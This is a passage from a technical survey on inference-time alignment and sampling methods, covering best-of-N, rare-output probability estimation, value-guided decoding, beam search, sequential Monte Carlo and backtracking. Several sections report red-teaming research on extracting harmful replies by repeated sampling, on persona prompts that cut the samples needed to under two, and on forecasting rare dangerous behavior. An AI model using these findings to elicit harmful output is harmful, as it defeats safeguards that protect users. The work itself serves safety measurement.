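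Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task to see whether this happens. KL divergence from the data grew in proportion to the length of the problems, but the coverage profile at the end of training didn't. During training, the divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best for best-of-N. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. This was a small artificial task, and a developer usually can't compute the profile for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the training data.

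A model can also have a good average profile and still never produce the behavior a developer wants. Suppose one training example in 10,000 shows some behavior and the model learns from 5,000 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them shows it, in which case a simple model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero. The KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.01%, the behavior's frequency in the data. Best-of-N would do well on nearly everything in the data but never produce this behavior. The coverage principle therefore supports using Best-of-N to select skills that are common in the training data, but offers much less support for using it to steer a model toward behavior that is rare there.

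### Why average results can improve more steadily

Benchmark results can make repeated sampling look more predictable than it is for a single prompt. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. They also described the trend as a power law,

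−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most problems are solved, the left side is approximately the unsolved share. With b = 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many samples.

This seems to conflict with the formula for pass@k, in which the chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that both can be true because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k samples is

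∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

On average, then, 1% of problems remain unsolved after 99 samples and 0.1% after 999, even though the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of samples. The easy problems are solved early, so after k samples most of the unsolved ones have p below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A small b means a large share of the problems have a tiny p.

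They checked this on 128 competition math problems given to the Pythia family of open models, and on 159 harmful requests given to several well-known models. The exponential formula fit each individual problem and request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception to the power law, as its average success rate on the harmful requests rose faster. Every request had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no long tail of very rare successes to slow the rise.

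A developer who wants one behavior on one prompt can't rely on a benchmark's average curve. If each sample has a 10⁻⁹ chance of showing that behavior, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raises the chance of success to only one in 100,000, however much the benchmark average improves over the same range.

### Estimating a very small probability

Knowing p before starting a search would help. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k samples and count the successes. If there are none, p is probably below 3/k, because a larger p would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. Zero successes in 10,000 samples therefore suggest that p is below 0.0003, but they don't show whether it is 10⁻⁵, which makes a search feasible for some purposes, or 10⁻²⁰, which makes it hopeless for any purpose.

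We can compute the probability of one exact text without sampling by multiplying the model's token probabilities. This gives a lower bound on p, but often a very loose one, because many other wordings would show the same behavior.

Importance sampling is more general. We sample from another distribution q, where the behavior is common, and correct for the change:

p = average over samples from q of [π₀(y)/q(y)] if y shows the behavior, and 0 otherwise

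For example, q could be the same model with a more suggestive prompt. If 10% of samples from q show the behavior and the average weight π₀(y)/q(y) on those samples is 10⁻⁵, then p is 10⁻⁶. We can compute the weights exactly because the model gives the probability of each text under both prompts. But with long texts, the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few samples may dominate the estimate.

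Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random inputs to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events. They checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion samples.

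One kind of method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. The other, activation extrapolation, fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers and extended it to unobserved values. The better extrapolation method split each set of internal numbers into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across samples, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but the recombination method also beat ordinary sampling.

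Importance sampling only works if one can find examples of the event. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but one can easily estimate how often a random input would by treating the hashes as random. Their experiments also differ from best-of-N, where the prompt is fixed, the output is random, and the behavior usually spans many tokens.

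Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models and asked how high p would be for the worst of many prompts. They measured p for each prompt in a small test set and then forecast the highest value in a much larger set. If Q(n) is the level of p that only one prompt in n reaches, their method assumes that

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−c)

for large n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extreme values, and they estimate C and c from the ten highest values in the test set.

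Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a p of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The negative natural logarithm of p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 0.2% and one in 100,000 will reach 1.7%. A behavior that looks negligible in a test with 1,000 prompts could appear regularly in a large deployment.

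In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all combinations of test size and deployment size. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5, so the method is usually close but occasionally very wrong. It underestimated the maximum 34% of the time, while the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are a concern because they give false reassurance.

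Most of these tests used the probability of one specific output, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, and assumed that later prompts would come from the same distribution.

Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar idea to forecast benchmark curves. They fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, including those with no successes so far, and calculate pass@k from it. On synthetic data where the true exponent b was known, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the usual error, equivalent to using 100 to 10,000 times less sampling compute. Neither forecast gives p for a particular prompt on which every sample has failed.

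### Changing the prompt

The variation between prompts also suggests that the easiest way to avoid a very small p is to change the prompt. The prompt used by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues could have asked for the timeout line that the grammar required. If that had raised the share of valid scripts from 0.4% to 40%, the average wait would have fallen from 250 samples to 2.5. The limit on selection rules would still apply, but to samples from the new prompt's distribution.

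Real prompts can have effects this large. In experiments by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, persona prompts cut the average number of samples needed to get a harmful reply from somewhere between 22 and 200 to fewer than two.

Examples can serve the same purpose as instructions. In *Best-of-Better-N*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026) combine them with best-of-N in a method called BoBN. Given a new prompt, the system retrieves relevant high-reward examples, and the base model rewrites them in the format and style of the task. The rewritten examples are added to the prompt before best-of-N runs as usual. On safety and math benchmarks with several models, they found that BoBN performed better than ordinary best-of-N at the same N, or matched its performance with a smaller N.

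BoBN needs good examples, which may be hard to find for very rare behavior. Someone could write them by hand, or run one long search and reuse the result. If p is one in a million, finding the first example takes a million samples on average. If putting that example in the prompt raises p to 1% on similar tasks, each later success takes only 100 samples on average. The compute used for the search is then spread over every later use, as in amortized optimization, but without changing the model's weights.

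Changing the prompt works best when the model can already produce the behavior but the original prompt makes it unlikely. If p is small because a problem is hard, an instruction to solve it correctly may barely help, although a worked solution to a similar problem might help more.

A new prompt can also have side effects that selection doesn't, because it can change the relative frequencies of outputs with the same score. A prompt that asks for a reckless financial adviser might make the replies less accurate or less polite as well as less cautious. With such a prompt in place, changing the scorer alone may no longer be enough to change the system's objective.

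## Scoring unfinished text to guide the next token

Redrawing only the failed steps can greatly reduce the sampling needed to reach a rare result. Suppose a result takes 20 correct steps, each with probability 1/2 if the earlier ones are right. Best-of-N with a perfect verifier needs about a million (2²⁰) complete attempts on average. Redrawing each step until a perfect checker accepts it takes only about 40 step draws on average, two per step.

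Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. With H steps, the computation needed to select whole outputs can grow as 2^H, while the computation needed to select step by step grows roughly in proportion to H.

The saving depends on assumptions. The checker has to catch every wrong step immediately and never reject a right one. The text has to divide into steps that the system can redraw separately, and each check has to take little compute. Most importantly, a correct step must never make the remaining steps harder. In a real proof, two opening steps can both be valid, yet the model might finish 90% of the proofs that start with one and 10% of those that start with the other. A checker that only detects mistakes gives both steps the same score. A value function is a better guide because it predicts how an unfinished text will turn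 out.

### The ideal guide

We can derive the best possible guide from the tilted distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. For an unfinished reply s, let M(s) be the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the complete replies y that the base model would produce by continuing s. Adding up π* over all replies that begin with s gives

π*(s) = π₀(s) · M(s) / Z

The probability of the next token z is the probability of s followed by z, divided by the probability of s:

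π*(z | s) = π₀(z | s) · M(sz) / M(s)

So the ideal guide multiplies each token's base probability by the expected exponentiated score of the completions that follow it. Dividing by M(s) only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Sampling every token by this rule reproduces the tilted distribution exactly. When we multiply the token probabilities together, each M in a numerator cancels with the same M in the next denominator, leaving only the first and last. Before the first token, M is the average over all replies, which is Z. After the last token, there is nothing left to average over, so M is e^(r(y)/β). The product is π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, which is the tilted distribution.

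In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the same rule with a value function V(s) = β ln M(s), which has the same units as the score. Each token's multiplier is then e^(V(sz)/β).

With a pass-or-fail verifier, we can replace M(s) with the probability that the base model's completion of s will pass. The guided model then produces only passing outputs, with the same relative probabilities as under the base model.

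The only difficulty is therefore finding M. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible completion, which is typically intractable, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out. A learned approximation has errors that can build up over many steps.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model is answering the question about savings and has written "With your savings, you could". It has three candidates for the next token. The scorer rates the caution of complete replies from 0 to 4, and β is 1.

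| Next token | Base probability | Scores of completions | Average score | M | Probability with ideal guide | Probability with average-score guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 60% | 0 (90% of the time) or 4 (10%) | 0.4 | 6.4 | 43% | 23% |
| diversify | 30% | always 2 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 25% | 58% |
| ask | 10% | 0 or 4, equally often | 2.0 | 27.8 | 32% | 19% |

For "buy", M is 0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e⁴, or about 6.4. Multiplying by the base probability gives 3.8, and the same calculation gives 2.2 and 2.8 for the other two tokens. Dividing each result by their total, 8.8, gives the ideal guide's probabilities.

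"Diversify" and "ask" have the same average score, but "ask" has a much higher M because it can lead to a 4, and guidance on later tokens will make that outcome likely. The same is true of "buy". A reply that starts with "buy" might recommend buying only a small amount, and guidance raises the probability of such a cautious ending from 10% to 86%.

The last column uses e raised to the average score instead of M. If a later token determines the final score and the system guides that token too, the ideal guide scores 3.2 points on average, the average-score guide 2.7, and the base model 1.0. The ideal guide still scores higher than the average-score guide after subtracting the KL penalty, 2.18 to 1.94.

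### Learning a value function

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, started from Bayes' rule. For an attribute a, such as formality,

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a | text so far and next token)

The base model supplies the first factor on the right, and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier trains on every prefix of a text, labeled according to whether the complete text has the attribute. A formal sentence of 30 tokens gives 30 training examples, all labeled formal. The classifier therefore learns how often texts that begin a certain way turn out to be formal. During generation, it rates only the 200 most probable next tokens.

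In one test, FUDGE wrote second lines for 154 of Shakespeare's couplets. Each line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. The base model, GPT-2 Medium, never succeeded. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. In one couplet, FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable.

The 10 million texts that Yang and Klein generated for training contained practically no correct couplets, so a single classifier for meter, rhyme and sentence endings together would have had almost no positive examples. They avoided this shortage by training a separate predictor for each property and multiplying the probabilities, which is exact only if the three properties are independent given the text so far. Learning from final outcomes has the same problem in the 20-step example, where only one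 sampled attempt in a million would have a positive label. A value function can help a model produce rare behavior with little compute, but training it first requires finding examples of the behavior or breaking it into more common parts.

### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended this approach from yes-or-no attributes to numerical rewards. They train a prefix scorer, a separate model that predicts the average final reward if the base model continues from a given prefix. There are two versions of the training target:

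- CD-FUDGE samples complete replies from the base model and uses each reply's final reward as the target for all its prefixes. Any one target is noisy, but minimizing the squared error moves the predictions toward the average.
- CD-Q uses the prefix scorer's own predictions for prefixes one token longer, averaged according to the base model's probabilities. If the next token is equally likely to lead to a predicted reward of 2 or 4, the target is 3. Only a complete reply has its actual reward as the target.

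CD-Q can learn from replies that some other model wrote, but it needs the base model's token probabilities during training.

The simplest way to use the prefix scorer is to multiply each candidate next token's base probability by e^(λV), where V is the predicted reward and λ sets the strength of the guidance. This is the average-score guide from the example. Mudgal and colleagues prove that it is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, but Zhou and colleagues show that it can fail badly at the usual RLHF objective. In their example, one branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other gives 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. As the KL penalty shrinks, the average-score guide always picks the first branch, because its average reward is 0.1 and the second's is only 0.05. The ideal guide picks the second branch and then steers to the reward of 1.

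The other way is to select text block by block. The system samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats this until the reply is complete. This generates about as much text as best-of-K but can move much further from the base model, because it selects again at every block. With K = 6 and a reply of six blocks, it can make a reply up to 6⁶, or 46,656, times as likely, compared with at most six times for best-of-6. The KL divergence from the base model can reach 5.75 nats, and best-of-N would need about 850 samples to reach that.

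Mudgal and colleagues tested both methods on a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS. When the reward was the length of the reply, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 had about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance barely helped. Blockwise selection helped substantially but didn't match best-of-K at the same KL divergence. One reason may be that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. Even on complete replies, they matched human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

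### Why ordinary reward models misjudge fragments

A developer could avoid training a value function by scoring the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, but preference training compares only complete replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such training does not constrain the scores of fragments. A reward model could fit the preference data perfectly while scoring every fragment zero, in which case guidance would have no effect until the last token.

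Real reward models give fragments different scores, but sometimes for irrelevant reasons. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a fragment can score too low because it stops in the middle of a word. Even a fair rating of the text so far may be the wrong quantity for choosing the next token, because a fragment's value depends on how the reply might continue. For example, "With your savings, you could buy" is not cautious advice, but the full reply might be.

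Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the options on Qwen3-1.7B in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, using a separate reward model as the judge. Higher scores are better.

| Source of guidance | General instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | −6.47 |
| Ordinary reward model applied to fragments | −9.57 | −3.51 |
| Ordinary reward model applied to trial completions | −2.94 | −4.52 |
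| Trained value model | 5.53 | 16.25 |

On general instructions, scoring fragments directly was much worse than using no guidance. It helped a little with harmful requests, perhaps because the opening words of a reply often show whether the model is refusing.

Some evidence supports scoring fragments. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for partial and complete replies to 50 prompts and found that their correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. Some of this increase is inevitable because a longer fragment contains more of the final reply, and the correlation was weakest at the beginning, when the most text remains to be guided. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that an ordinary reward model was more accurate when the system cut the text at points where the language model was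 uncertain about the next token.

Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on partial replies. They assumed that if people preferred one complete reply to another, each prefix of the preferred reply was also better than the prefix of the same length from the other. With 10 candidates per token and a reward model about a twentieth the size of the base model, guidance added 47% to the computation needed for generation, while best-of-10 added 900%. The guided replies scored slightly higher than best-of-10 on summarization (2.36 versus 2.2), but lower on dialogue (−0.88 versus 0.17) and on general instructions (0.21 versus 1.15).

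### Recent results

A value function trained on ordinary base-model replies has mostly seen mediocre text, so guidance can produce text unlike any of its training examples. Zhou and colleagues address this by letting the guided model write the beginning of a reply and the base model finish it. The final reward is then a valid sample for estimating the ideal guide, even though the base model would rarely have written that beginning. They also learn the whole distribution of final rewards instead of only the average, so the system can calculate M for any β without retraining.

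A guide with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 69.1% to 78.4%. Controlled Decoding reached 77.8%, but with a higher KL divergence (6.39, compared with 2.65 for the first method). On the harder MATH benchmark, a guide of the same size raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%.

The learned function can also rate complete replies, which allows a direct comparison with best-of-N:

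| Model and benchmark | One ordinary reply | One guided reply | Best of 8 ordinary replies | Best of 8 guided replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 78.4% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 46.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

Guidance helped when the system generated one reply, but selecting from eight unguided replies helped more, and guiding those eight added almost nothing. Success on these problems wasn't very rare for the base model, so they don't test the case where guidance should help most.

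In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) retrain the value function on complete replies from the guided model. In a dialogue test, this raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1. They found little benefit from more than two rounds of training.

Guiding every token may also be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues apply their value model only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. The best results usually came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, and guiding more sometimes made the replies worse. With 20% to 40% of tokens guided, raw Qwen3 models matched their post-trained versions on most of the benchmarks. Raw Llama 3 models matched theirs only on safety, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the raw models' less fluent writing. Guiding about 20% of tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Hu and colleagues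 scored replies mainly with a reward model from the same series as the one that supplied the training rewards, although GPT-4o's ratings showed similar trends.

### What happens when the objective changes

A value function is harder to replace than a scorer because M depends on both the scorer and the base model. In the three-token example, M for "buy" is 6.4. Switching to a base model whose "buy" replies end cautiously 50% of the time instead of 10% raises M to 27.8 with the same scorer. Keeping the original model but reversing the scorer to reward recklessness raises M to 49.2.

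The old value of M isn't enough to calculate the new one. A token whose completions all score 1.85 also has an M of 6.4, but reversing the scorer changes it to only 8.6. A new objective therefore usually means sampling replies, scoring them and training another value function, which can be a large job. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used 2.5 million reasoning traces to train a value model for the single objective of reaching a correct answer. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a value model that predicts only how much longer a reply will be. Running it takes about 33 milliseconds per guided token, which adds roughly 17 seconds to a 500-token reply if the system guides every token.

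Guidance thus takes less compute than best-of-N to produce rare behavior. Neither method simply swaps one objective for another, but changing the objective is harder with guidance.

Value functions transfer between base models better in practice than the theory suggests. Mudgal and colleagues moved their Controlled Decoding value function to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and it still performed about as well as best-of-K, although Rashid and colleagues say the method needs a new value function for every base model. Liu and colleagues trained a value function on replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It raised that model's reward by 11.8 points, and the rewards of the 1-billion and 8-billion versions by 11.5 and 12.8. These transfers probably worked because related models continue a given prefix in similar ways. Each transfer stayed within one model family, so the results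 don't show that a value function would work equally well with an unrelated model.

### Avoiding a new value function

If the new objective is a mixture of old ones, a developer may be able to combine existing value functions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the developer can add Controlled Decoding's predictions for two rewards with any weights. Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty this way to make replies more helpful and harmless without making them longer, though the penalty reduced the improvement. The ideal guide is harder to combine because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. FUDGE multiplies probabilities, which is exact only for independent attributes. Controlled Decoding's guide is easier to reuse for several objectives, although it is less accurate for a single one.

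A reward model trained on fragments, like that of Rashid and colleagues, doesn't depend on any particular base model. But it needs training for each new objective, and it can't account for how a particular model is likely to continue a fragment. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that preference data usually contain only one or a few continuations of each fragment. The reward model may therefore score one fragment higher than another even though its best continuation is worse.

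Another option is to complete the reply for every candidate token and score the results. This works with any scorer and any base model, but *GenARM* (2024) notes that it greatly increases the computation needed for generation. For a 200-token reply with 10 candidates per token, generating one completion per candidate takes about 200,000 tokens in total, as many as best-of-1,000. The score of a single completion is also a very noisy estimate of M.

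In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) score only complete replies. Their system starts with the best of four replies, cuts it at a random point, and has the base model write a new ending. If the new reply scores higher, the system keeps it. If it scores lower by d, the system keeps it with probability e^(−d/β). Repeating this many times produces samples from the tilted distribution. With an ordinary reward model, the method raised the Qwen3-8B base model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 8.8 to 44.5.

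The method requires generating text repeatedly, and it works best when partial improvements raise the score. In the 20-step example, a verifier that checks only the final result gives an attempt with 19 correct steps the same score as one with none, so rewriting endings would still take around a million attempts or more.

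## Tree search, resampling and backtracking

Most of the guided methods described so far write one text from left to right and never revise it, so an early mistake stays in the output. A system can instead spread its computation over several partial drafts and drop the ones that turn out badly. It can also delete tokens from a single draft and try again.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number W of drafts and repeats these steps:

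1. The base model extends every draft with several candidate tokens or sentences.
2. A process verifier scores each extended draft.
3. The system keeps the W highest-scoring drafts and drops the rest.

Other kinds of tree search can return to a draft they set aside. Beam search finds the highest-scoring output if the beam is wide enough to hold every possible draft. At practical widths, it can miss that output even when the value function is perfectly accurate.

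Beam search guided by a value function can miss the outputs with the highest reward, as an example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows. Each output has 20 binary tokens, and the base model picks each token at random. Outputs that start with 1 get a reward of 1/512. Outputs that start with 0 get a reward of 1 if their last ten tokens are all 0 and no reward otherwise, so they average 1/1,024. For the first ten tokens, the value function is therefore twice as high for every draft that starts with 1 as for any that starts with 0. By the tenth token there are 512 possible drafts that start with 1, so a beam of 512 or fewer contains only these, and the search ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling outputs in proportion to base probability times reward gets the full reward of 1 a third of the time.

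Scores that measure only correctness can lead a search to keep adding steps that are valid but don't help solve the problem. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a math problem on which beam search kept expanding a recurrence. Each step was correct, but the search never reached the argument about primes and divisibility that would have solved the problem.

### How small errors build up

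Sampling in proportion to estimated value avoids the trap in the 20-token example, but it is sensitive to errors in the estimates. Suppose a reply has 100 sentences. At each step, the base model is equally likely to write a plain accurate sentence, a technical accurate sentence or a false one. A reply passes if it contains no false sentences, so each sentence in a passing reply is equally likely to be plain or technical. Suppose also that the value function catches every false sentence but rates any draft that ends in a plain sentence 10% too high, and that no estimate is off by more than 10%, however long the draft.

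Step-by-step guidance then picks a plain sentence with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, every time. A reply of 100 plain sentences becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as likely as one of 100 technical sentences, although the two should be equally likely. For replies of 100 sentences, the largest error in the probability of any event is 0.19. It rises to 0.55 with 1,000 sentences and 0.98 with 10,000, at which point the guided distribution barely overlaps the correct one. Rohatgi and colleagues call this effect error amplification, and the example here is adapted from their three-letter example.

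This happens because inexact estimates don't cancel from one step to the next the way the ideal guide's M terms do. Guidance still rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, but this is no longer the same as dividing by the estimate for the current draft, so the 10% bonus for a plain sentence is never removed.

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) analyze the Bellman error, which measures how far the estimate for a draft differs from the average of the estimates one step later. Discrepancies of 10% per step can multiply to a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps, while discrepancies of 1% multiply to at most 2.7. They prove that if the Bellman error is on the order of 1/T for a text of T steps, the computation needed for accurate sampling grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. With larger errors, some tasks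 still take exponential computation. They also prove that guiding a single draft without some correction can't become arbitrarily accurate unless the value function is perfect.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes this correction by keeping many drafts and copying the promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use learned estimates of M, which they call twist functions. In the simplest version, the system repeats three operations on K drafts:

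1. Extend: the base model adds a token to each draft.
2. Weight: each draft gets a weight equal to its new estimate of M divided by its previous one.
3. Resample: the system draws K drafts from the current set with probabilities proportional to their weights, so it may copy some drafts several times and lose others.

At the last token, the actual exponentiated score replaces the estimate.

In the savings example, the candidates "buy", "diversify" and "ask" had base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and M was 6.4, 7.4 and 27.8. If ten drafts split six, three and one, resampling produces on average 4.3 copies of "buy", 2.5 of "diversify" and 3.2 of "ask", which matches the ideal guide's probabilities. But in 35% of runs, none of the ten drafts contains "ask", so resampling can't add it.

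As K grows, such gaps become rarer and the output approaches the tilted distribution, even if the twist functions are inaccurate. Dividing by the previous estimate restores the cancellation. In the example with plain sentences, the inflated rating multiplies a draft's weight by 1.1 at one step and divides it by 1.1 at the next.

The weights also provide an unbiased estimate of Z, the sum that normalizes the tilted distribution. With a pass-or-fail scorer, Z is the base model's probability of passing, so SMC can estimate the probability of rare behavior as well as produce it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding exact samples by rejection could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. SMC with learned twists sampled almost exactly when K was large. When the twists were also used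 to choose each token, the required K fell by orders of magnitude, and resampling made no noticeable difference. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the learned twists rather than from resampling.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for N drafts of H steps:

error ≤ H · √(C(D + 1)/N)

The error is the largest difference in the probability of any event. C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step, and D measures the inaccuracy of the value function. With 100 steps, C = 2 and a perfect value function, two million drafts guarantee an error of at most 0.1. This is only an upper bound, but they also show that even with a perfect value function, SMC can need a number of drafts proportional to √H, where ordinary guidance needs one. A variant that adds rejection sampling fixes this.

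In practice, SMC can help with far fewer drafts. Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 drafts was more accurate than best-of-32 on most of the 500 competition problems in Math500. Surprisingly, a less accurate value function, as measured by D, often went with higher accuracy on the problems. The theory predicted sampling error well in their simpler tests, but it doesn't yet explain why SMC helps with math.

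### Erasing the last few tokens

Backtracking needs only one draft. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study process verifiers that accept a draft if some continuation of it would satisfy a constraint and reject it otherwise. They measure query complexity, the average number of times an algorithm queries the model for a token. If each of a text's D tokens has even odds of being acceptable, as in the earlier 20-step example, generating complete attempts takes D·2^D queries, while checking after each token takes 2D.

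The savings can leave out the computation the verifier does. Suppose each token decides whether to include a number in a sum, and the sum has to equal a given total. A finished selection is easy to check by adding it up, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A perfect process verifier would make the task easy for the model, so the verifier's own task, deciding whether a partial selection can still reach the total, must be hard.

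Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier can distort the distribution. Suppose the model writes three random bits, at least one of which must be 0. The verifier accepts every partial string, but after 11 it rejects a final 1, so the model must write 110. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six valid strings an eighth of the time, although all seven should be equally likely.

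Botta and colleagues' algorithm generates text until the verifier rejects the draft. It then erases the last B tokens (B is called the stride), rewrites them using the model's most probable choices, and continues. A quota limits how often it can backtrack. Erasing several tokens can help because the mistake may have started earlier, with an unusual sequence that the model handles badly.

They trained a small model to write balanced brackets, mostly of one type, and then gave it prompts dominated by the other type. For prompts where it failed, they took the text up to just before the error, forced one backtrack at that point without using a verifier, and then sampled as usual. They measured how often the model completed the text correctly.

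| Tokens erased | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

When a trained verifier decided when to backtrack, allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised accuracy to 0.921 on the prompts the model handled worst. The verifier was a single linear layer on top of the model's internal representations, trained on 792 examples. On 10,000 new prompts of the same unusual kind, four backtracks of four tokens each reduced errors from 240 to 179.

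The gains were also modest on a more realistic task, in which the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking raised the share of requested test cases that were both distinct and correct from 0.660 to 0.714. With a verifier that gave random answers, the share was 0.663, and with a perfect one it was 0.719, so a better verifier would have added almost nothing. Increasing the stride from 4 to 10 lowered the share to 0.622, perhaps because the model made new mistakes in the text it had to rewrite.

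### Backtracking as a random walk

Botta and colleagues had to choose the stride, the quota and the rejection threshold by trial and error. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, derives the probability of backtracking from the value function instead. It treats all possible partial texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root and complete texts at the leaves, and takes a random walk on it. From a partial text s, it chooses between these moves:

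- Delete the last token, with weight M̂(s), where M̂ is the estimate of M.
- Add token z, with weight π₀(z | s) · M̂(sz).

The algorithm divides the weights by their total to get probabilities. When the text is complete, it can only delete. At each step it has a 50% chance of staying where it is, which the convergence proof requires.

The walk undoes the distortion from the inflated ratings of plain sentences, because the 10% error that makes a plain sentence easier to add also makes it easier to remove. The chance that the next move is a deletion is 51% if the draft ends in a plain sentence and 49% if it ends in a technical one.

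Multiplying the weights of all moves from s by π₀(s) shows why this cancels exactly. The moves from s to sz and back then both have weight π₀(sz) · M̂(sz). A random walk with equal weights in both directions eventually spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the moves from it. A complete text y has only one such move, with weight π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) if its score is exact. Among complete texts, the walk therefore converges to the tilted distribution, regardless of errors in the estimates for partial texts.

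Errors in the estimates affect how long the walk takes. The main theorem assumes that every estimate for a partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that scores for complete texts are exact. Under these assumptions, about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the distribution of complete texts arbitrarily close to the tilted distribution. If estimates are off by a factor of two, this bound is 16 times larger than with exact estimates. The walk may stop at a partial text, so getting a complete one can take on the order of H runs, or H³ moves in total. A known modification reduces this total to about H².

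Learned value functions usually have some larger errors, so Rohatgi and colleagues prove another theorem that assumes a limit only on the average error and doesn't need exact final scores. The number of moves then grows as H⁵, and the theorem guarantees coverage, meaning that most outputs from the tilted distribution are at most about H times less likely under VGB. With a pass-or-fail scorer, best-of-N on VGB's outputs can then nearly match the tilted distribution's average reward, using N proportional to H.

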